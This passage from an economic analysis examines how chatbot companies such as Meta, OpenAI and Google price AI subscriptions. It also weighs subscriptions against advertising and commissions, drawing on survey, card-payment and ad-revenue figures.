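Meta's behaviour after June also suggests that it wasn't trying to undercut its rivals on price. When Google cut AI Plus to $4.99, Meta had not yet sold Core outside the test countries. If Meta had wanted to be the cheapest, it would have lowered its price before the global launch, but it kept Core at $7.99.

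Most of the American internet users in EMARKETER's survey had never tried Meta AI. That might have given Meta a reason to charge less, but people who don't use a free chatbot won't start paying for it because the price is $4.99 instead of $7.99.

Competition explains much less about Meta's choice of countries. OpenAI and Google began their low-priced tiers in India and Indonesia, two very large markets, at about $4.50. Meta began in much smaller markets and announced the full American price. At most, it copied the idea of trying a cheap plan abroad before selling it at home. By June, people in the test countries could also buy ChatGPT Go, so Meta could see how its plans sold against a competitor's.

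### Showing investors a return

Most reports said Meta launched the subscriptions because it needed to show investors that its AI spending would pay off. In April, Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, and its shares fell. A month later it announced the subscriptions, and its shares rose 3.7%, according to Katanich's *Meta launches subscription push to ease investor concerns over soaring AI costs*.

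Meta was worth more than $1 trillion, so a rise of that size added at least $37 billion to its value. If 1% of the people in the three countries had paid for Core, the test would have brought in about $35 million a year, roughly a thousandth of that amount. This would explain why Meta told the whole world about a test in three small countries.

However, investors had other news to react to on 27 May. Meta began selling its app plans worldwide, which was likely to bring in revenue sooner than the AI test. At the annual shareholders' meeting that day, Mark Zuckerberg said that outside companies had asked to buy computing power from Meta, and that it could rent out spare capacity if it built too many data centres. Financial News reported that Meta had never publicly mentioned this possibility. Investors worried about wasted data centres may have found it more reassuring than a $7.99 subscription.

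The fall in April can't have given Meta the idea, because MediaPost reported that Meta had already said in January it was planning new subscriptions. The fall may have made Meta hurry, or announce the AI plans before they were ready to sell. Investors had worried about the cost of Meta's AI well before April, so they could have influenced the original plan too.

Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, told Euronews that the subscriptions were unlikely to be a major driver at launch. He thought the inclusion of AI models was more significant, as a sign that Meta was looking for ways to earn money from its capital spending. That seems right as an explanation of why Meta wanted paid AI plans in 2026, but it doesn't explain the $7.99 price or the choice of Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, since investors would have been as happy with a price of $9.99 or a test in Canada.

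Most likely, investors and the cost of computing pushed Meta to start charging, OpenAI and Google had already set the price, and Meta picked small countries with very different incomes to limit the effect of mistakes and learn how demand varied. Only the explanation of the price has strong evidence. The main evidence for the explanation of the countries is that the creator test used a similar mix, and Meta may have had practical reasons that outsiders would not guess, such as which local teams had time to help.

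### Subscription revenue beside advertising and AI spending

Reuters reported 15 million "subscriptions and trials." If all of them were paid Core subscriptions, they would bring in $1.4 billion a year, enough to cover less than four days of Meta's capital spending. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, and at that rate the subscriptions would add about 0.6% to annual revenue.

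The figure above illustrates scale and doesn't estimate what Meta earns, since the 15 million include trials and single-app plans. Suppose 5 million were on free trials, 7 million had one app plan at about $3 a month, 2.5 million had Core and 500,000 had Premium. They would pay about $612 million a year, less than half the figure above, and Apple and Google would take a share of that. A few hundred thousand businesses on the $49.99 plan would raise the total.

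The 15 million figure also dates from when much of the world couldn't yet buy the AI plans. The Next Web put Meta AI's monthly users at roughly 1 billion and calculated what Meta would earn if 5% of them paid for the cheaper plan. The table adds two other shares, taken from Grok and ChatGPT, and compares the results with $140 billion, the midpoint of Meta's latest forecast for 2026 capital spending.

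| Share of Meta AI's users who pay for Core | Revenue per year, before fees | Compared with $140 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6%, as for SuperGrok in March | $1.5 billion | 1.1% |
| 5%, The Next Web's assumption | $4.8 billion | 3.4% |
| 7.5%, roughly as for ChatGPT late in the year | $7.2 billion | 5.1% |

Even the last row is optimistic, because ChatGPT's figure is a share of weekly rather than monthly users, and many of Meta AI's users come across it while doing something else on WhatsApp or Instagram.

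Servers and data centres last for years, so expecting Meta to cover the whole $140 billion in one year is too strict a test. That would take 1.46 billion Core subscribers, which is more people than use Meta AI. If Meta spread the cost over five years, about 290 million subscribers would be enough, but it would then need more to cover the next year's spending. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta's capital spending was $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so it rose by about 80% in a year.

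Subscriptions look more substantial when compared with Meta's other non-advertising income. Meta earned a combined $885 million from paid WhatsApp messaging and app subscriptions in the first quarter, according to MediaPost. At that rate, another $1.4 billion a year from subscriptions would raise that income by about 40%.

But most of the return on Meta's AI spending would have to come from advertising, which Meta has long said AI makes more effective. Meta's third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier. If better AI produced even a tenth of that increase, it was earning Meta about $5.3 billion a year, more than three times what 15 million Core subscribers would pay.

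## Subscriptions, advertising and commissions as ways to pay for chatbots

Chatbot companies can charge users, advertisers, or the shops and employers that benefit when people use AI. Most now try several at once, and they disagree about which will matter most.

The research firm Recon Analytics argues for subscriptions on the grounds that ads bring in separate revenue without persuading more people to pay, and that Anthropic's ad-free Claude turns free users into subscribers at nearly twice ChatGPT's rate. The best evidence for this view is how much subscriptions already earn. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that consumer subscriptions made up about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026.

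OpenAI comes closest to betting on advertising, since it forecast internally that most Plus subscribers would leave for cheaper plans with ads. It is more cautious in public, where its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls advertising "one pillar" of its business, alongside subscriptions and sales to companies and developers. The strongest evidence for advertising is that ChatGPT's ads reached a pace of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch.

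Mark Zuckerberg expects agents to earn mainly from businesses, through commissions and business subscriptions. His evidence is that more than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it. OpenAI has tried selling goods too. In September 2025 it began letting people buy from merchants including Etsy and Walmart inside ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

### How many people pay

Egan and colleagues used anonymised card records from the payments company Fiserv, covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning less than $50,000.

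Other estimates of the share who pay are similar. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) puts it at 3% of households, and *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026) put it at 4.5% of consumers in October for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A little over half of American adults use generative AI, so 2.9% of consumers is roughly 5% of users. *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (数码速览, 2026) gave the same share of ChatGPT users worldwide in August.

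However, the card data probably miss some subscribers. If 2.4% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States paid OpenAI, that would be 6.5 million people. The company had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so only about one in eight would be in the United States. A subscription bought in an iPhone app appears on a card statement as a payment to Apple, so the researchers may not have been able to count it. Nordqvist notes that the researchers tried to exclude people's secondary cards by counting only months with at least 20 transactions, which cut the sample to 82 million (*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, 2026). He also notes that one of the four researchers is a paid Fiserv consultant.

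CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, which uses data from the bank PNC, reports that the vast majority of paying households spend $20 a month, the price of a standard tier. If 2.9% of American adults paid that much, they would spend about $1.9 billion a year on chatbots. If 4.5% did, the total would be $2.9 billion.

Recon Analytics puts Claude's conversion rate at roughly 43%. That can't be a share of everyone who uses the free version, because the firm's figure for ChatGPT would be more than 20%, while OpenAI's own counts imply 7% to 8%. The firm may have surveyed a narrower group, such as regular users. Its comparison between the two chatbots could still be right, though the firm concedes that Claude's early users were unusually likely to pay.

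### How long they stay

Depending on the provider, 20% to 45% of customers were still paying a year later. According to IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a summary of the same study, OpenAI kept about 45%, xAI 33%, Anthropic 30% and Google 25%. Netflix and Spotify each kept nearly 70%.

Only 77% of OpenAI's new customers were still paying after one month, but those who stayed left much more slowly. The share still paying fell to 45% over the next 11 months, an average loss of just under 5% a month. On these figures, the average new customer makes between seven and eight monthly payments in the first year, or about $154 on a $20 plan. PNC's average subscription lasted seven months.

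Some apparent cancellations aren't real, because a customer who moves from OpenAI's website to its iPhone app would seem to have left. But many people do switch. IT之家 reports that in the month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people switching to it or resubscribing rose by about 25%. A subscription business can survive this turnover, but it has to keep winning customers back with new models, which are expensive to develop.

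### What chatbots are worth to people

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked Americans who use AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for money. They offered each person one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. They could then estimate how much the tools were worth to different users by comparing how many people accepted each amount. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and kept 1,908 responses from a second survey in March 2026.

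| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation needed for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated value to all US users per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The average is far above the median because a few people value AI very highly, and 12% refused even $500. That should encourage companies that sell $200 plans. The median valuation of $11.48 falls between the prices of a low tier and a standard one.

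These amounts don't measure what people would pay, though. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would spend to get it, and the offers were hypothetical. More importantly, the question covered every chatbot at once. Someone might want $30 a month to give up all of them but lose only $2 worth of convenience by moving from ChatGPT to free Gemini, so OpenAI could charge that person no more than $2.

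Both studies suggest that this is common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Egan and colleagues found that consumers' preferences for particular providers were much weaker than their preferences for AI overall. That would explain how tools worth $172 billion a year to Americans could bring in only $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, according to an estimate cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

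### What ChatGPT's ads have earned

OpenAI's ad revenue has grown quickly. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports the latest figures from the company's finance chief. Dividing each by ChatGPT's weekly users at about that time gives the revenue per user:

| | Annualized ad revenue | Weekly users | Ad revenue per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
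| End of August 2026 | $1 billion | 1 billion | 8 cents |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | 1.2 billion | 14 cents |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | 1.2 billion | 21 cents |

The figure in the last row may be temporarily high, because retailers spend unusually heavily on ads around Cyber Monday. All three rows understate what OpenAI earns per person who sees ads, because Plus and Pro subscribers and users in some countries don't see them.

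Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's and Facebook's success but doubts that its situation is the same. Google launched AdWords in 2000 and first earned more than $1 billion in a year in 2003. OpenAI reached its first billion faster, but it started with about 900 million weekly users and with advertisers who had been buying online ads for two decades. Some of those advertisers were experimenting and may not come back. Days before OpenAI announced its first billion, ad agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

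OpenAI still earns much more from subscriptions than from ads. If it has 90 million consumer subscribers, subscriptions bring in between 38 cents and $1.50 a month per weekly user, depending on how many subscribers have Go and how many have Plus. Ads bring in 14 to 21 cents a month per weekly user. That amounts to $2 billion to $3 billion a year, or 6% to 9% of the $35 billion in total revenue OpenAI has projected for 2026.

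Ads don't yet make up for the $12 a month that OpenAI loses when an American switches from Plus to Go. Even at ten times the average ad revenue, an American Go subscriber would bring in only about $1.40 to $2.10 a month from ads.

Users may put up with ads to avoid paying. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that people preferred a version with ads as a compromise between free and paid ones, but intrusive ads made them less engaged. In the model in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), tougher competition gives a company more reason to show free users answers without ads, especially users who are close to subscribing, since ads can drive away people who might later have paid.

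### Ads in Google's and Meta's AI products

Google has shown ads with AI answers in its search engine since 2024, but it doesn't mention any in its descriptions of the Gemini app. Recon Analytics predicts that the app will have ads before the end of 2027. Google can wait because it can already earn ad revenue when someone asks a question in Search instead of Gemini.

Meta can make money from conversations without putting ads in the chat. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use what people say to Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks the chatbot about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta excluded conversations about topics such as health, religion and politics, and it did not launch the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. But Meta has promised not to share Muse conversations with its ad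 systems.

### How much advertising would equal a subscription

A $7.99 plan that 3% of users buy brings in 24 cents a month per user, before fees. A service with no paid plan would have to earn that much in advertising from every user to match it. The amount rises in proportion to the share who subscribe:

| Share of users who subscribe | $7.99 plan, before fees | $7.99 plan, after Apple's 30% | $19.99 plan, before fees |
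|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.08 | $0.06 | $0.20 |
| 3% | $0.24 | $0.17 | $0.60 |
| 5% | $0.40 | $0.28 | $1.00 |
| 7.5% | $0.60 | $0.42 | $1.50 |
| 10% | $0.80 | $0.56 | $2.00 |

ChatGPT's ad revenue per user was 14 cents before the holidays and 21 cents after Cyber Monday, equal to selling a $7.99 plan to 1.7% and 2.6% of users, respectively. A chatbot that converts only 1% or 2% of its users, as Grok did with SuperGrok, might therefore earn about as much from ads as from a low-priced tier, if it could sell ads as well as OpenAI does. One that converts 7.5% would need about three times ChatGPT's best ad revenue per user to match the revenue from that tier.

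Companies can combine subscriptions and advertising. If 3% of users subscribed and the other 97% brought in 14 cents each from ads, the service would earn an average of 38 cents per user.

Whether 14 cents a month covers the cost depends on what people do with the chatbot. At Google's 2026 developer price, it pays for about 50 ordinary answers but only five long reasoning ones. Advertising can probably support casual text chat already, since the companies' own costs should be below developer prices. It can't support much video or long reasoning, which are what most paid plans now sell.

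### Commissions and business customers

At an assumed 3% commission, a chatbot would need $8 of shopping per user each month to earn 24 cents per user. If each order were $200, 4 in 100 users would have to place one every month. That is plausible for Muse, given how many of its early users shop, but they are unlikely to be typical of chatbot users. Doubao earned only about 2 cents a month per daily user before it introduced subscriptions, which is discouraging.

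There is much better evidence that businesses will pay for AI directly. Egan and colleagues report that only about 20% of Anthropic's revenue comes from consumers, and OpenAI's consumer share has been falling. Businesses also tend to stay longer. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, cites a survey in which the median company selling software to businesses kept 91% of its recurring revenue after a year. That is far above OpenAI's 45%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the survey measured revenue rather than customers.

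Most of these businesses are buying AI for their own staff and software, while Zuckerberg's plan for Muse requires businesses to pay to reach people who use a free chatbot. A company could still choose to use its profits from selling AI to businesses to help pay for free chat.

### Falling costs and steady prices

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of some tasks has fallen even faster. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test went from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

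If the cost of providing a $20 plan fell 13-fold each year, competition should have forced its price down long ago. The study of card payments by Egan and colleagues gives some idea of how far. Its model implies that a 10% price rise would cut the number of paying customers by 46%, according to IT之家, presumably if only one provider raised its price. With customers that sensitive to price, the standard pricing formula puts the most profitable price at about 1.28 times the cost of serving one more customer. A $20 price would then fit a cost of about $15.65, and if that cost halved, the most profitable price would be about $10.

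Companies have spent the savings on better models and new features, so the standard price hasn't fallen. Hard reasoning takes about 25 times as much energy as ordinary answers, which would cancel out about 15 months of progress at Epoch's rate. Agents use even more. Since customers move to whichever company has just released a stronger model, a company with cheaper computing may gain more by improving its $20 plan than by cutting the price.

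Lower costs have mostly benefited people who pay little or nothing. OpenAI removed its limits on text chat for free users on 10 August, 数码速览 reported. Google cut its low tier to $4.99 in June. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, the 14 cents that now buys 50 ordinary answers would buy about 650 next year. Advertising would then cover the cost of nearly all text chat, and subscriptions would depend even more on whatever is new and expensive to provide.

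Cheaper AI may not lead people to spend more on it overall. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that when the price of a model falls by 10%, its use rises by slightly more than 10% in the short run, so total spending barely changes. The study covered pay-per-use sales of model access, and subscribers on a flat fee may behave differently.

Yumei Dou, founder of the research and investment firm InAI Capital, told Lisa that flat-fee plans are "squeezed from both sides" because close substitutes hold prices down while each customer's usage rises. According to vinvashishta's *The AI Labs Have A $7 Doritos Problem*, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run other companies' agent software on their plans and made them pay by usage instead. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* suggests that a flat subscription plus a usage charge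 can be one of the most profitable arrangements. Google and xAI already come close to this by letting subscribers buy more usage when they run out.

### Why the prices are so similar

Similar costs do not explain the shared $20 price well. The price has stayed the same since 2023 while the cost of producing a given answer has fallen steeply, and by outside estimates one $20 plan includes more than five times as much usage as another.

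Google and Meta probably copied OpenAI's $8 price for their low tiers, since both entered the US market within a cent of it. The standard tier's $20 price also began with copying but is now customary, and CBS News calls it "roughly the going rate". Buyers expect it, so a newcomer can charge $20 without having to justify the price.

Customers' willingness to switch also helps keep the price stable. If 100 people pay $20 a month, the company collects $2,000. If it alone raises the price to $22 and loses 46 of them, it collects $1,188. Cutting the price to $18 would bring in $2,628 if 46 people joined from rivals. But rivals can match a cut within days, and if only five people join, the company collects $1,890. A company that expects its rivals to match cuts but not increases therefore has little reason to make either change.

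The low tier partly tests this argument, with mixed results. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* described Google's June cut as bringing to the United States a price war that had begun in poorer countries. Six months later, neither OpenAI nor Meta had followed. They may have decided few customers would leave, because Go and Core offer things that Google's plan doesn't. They may also care less about their low tiers than about the people who could be paying $20.

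### What large audiences and bundles are worth

Meta and Google can offer a chatbot to billions of people who already use their other products, without paying to find them. This advantage should matter more if chatbots are close substitutes, since people will often use whichever one is easiest to reach. Google has gone further by connecting Gemini to its users' email, photos and search history, which a rival can't easily reproduce.

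There is little sign so far that this keeps people paying. In the card data, Google's subscribers were the most likely to leave, even though their plans included online storage. But the data end in April 2026, only a few months after Google began connecting Gemini to personal data. Some of those who left may have signed up at a discount and cancelled when the price went up.

A large audience is more clearly useful for advertising. Meta earns about $5.10 a month from each daily user of its apps. If conversations with Meta AI helped it choose better ads and raised that revenue by 4.7%, it would gain 24 cents per user each month. That is as much as it would collect by selling Core to 3% of the same people, and Apple would take no share of the ad revenue. OpenAI has no social network to show such ads on, so it has to put them in the chatbot or charge for subscriptions.
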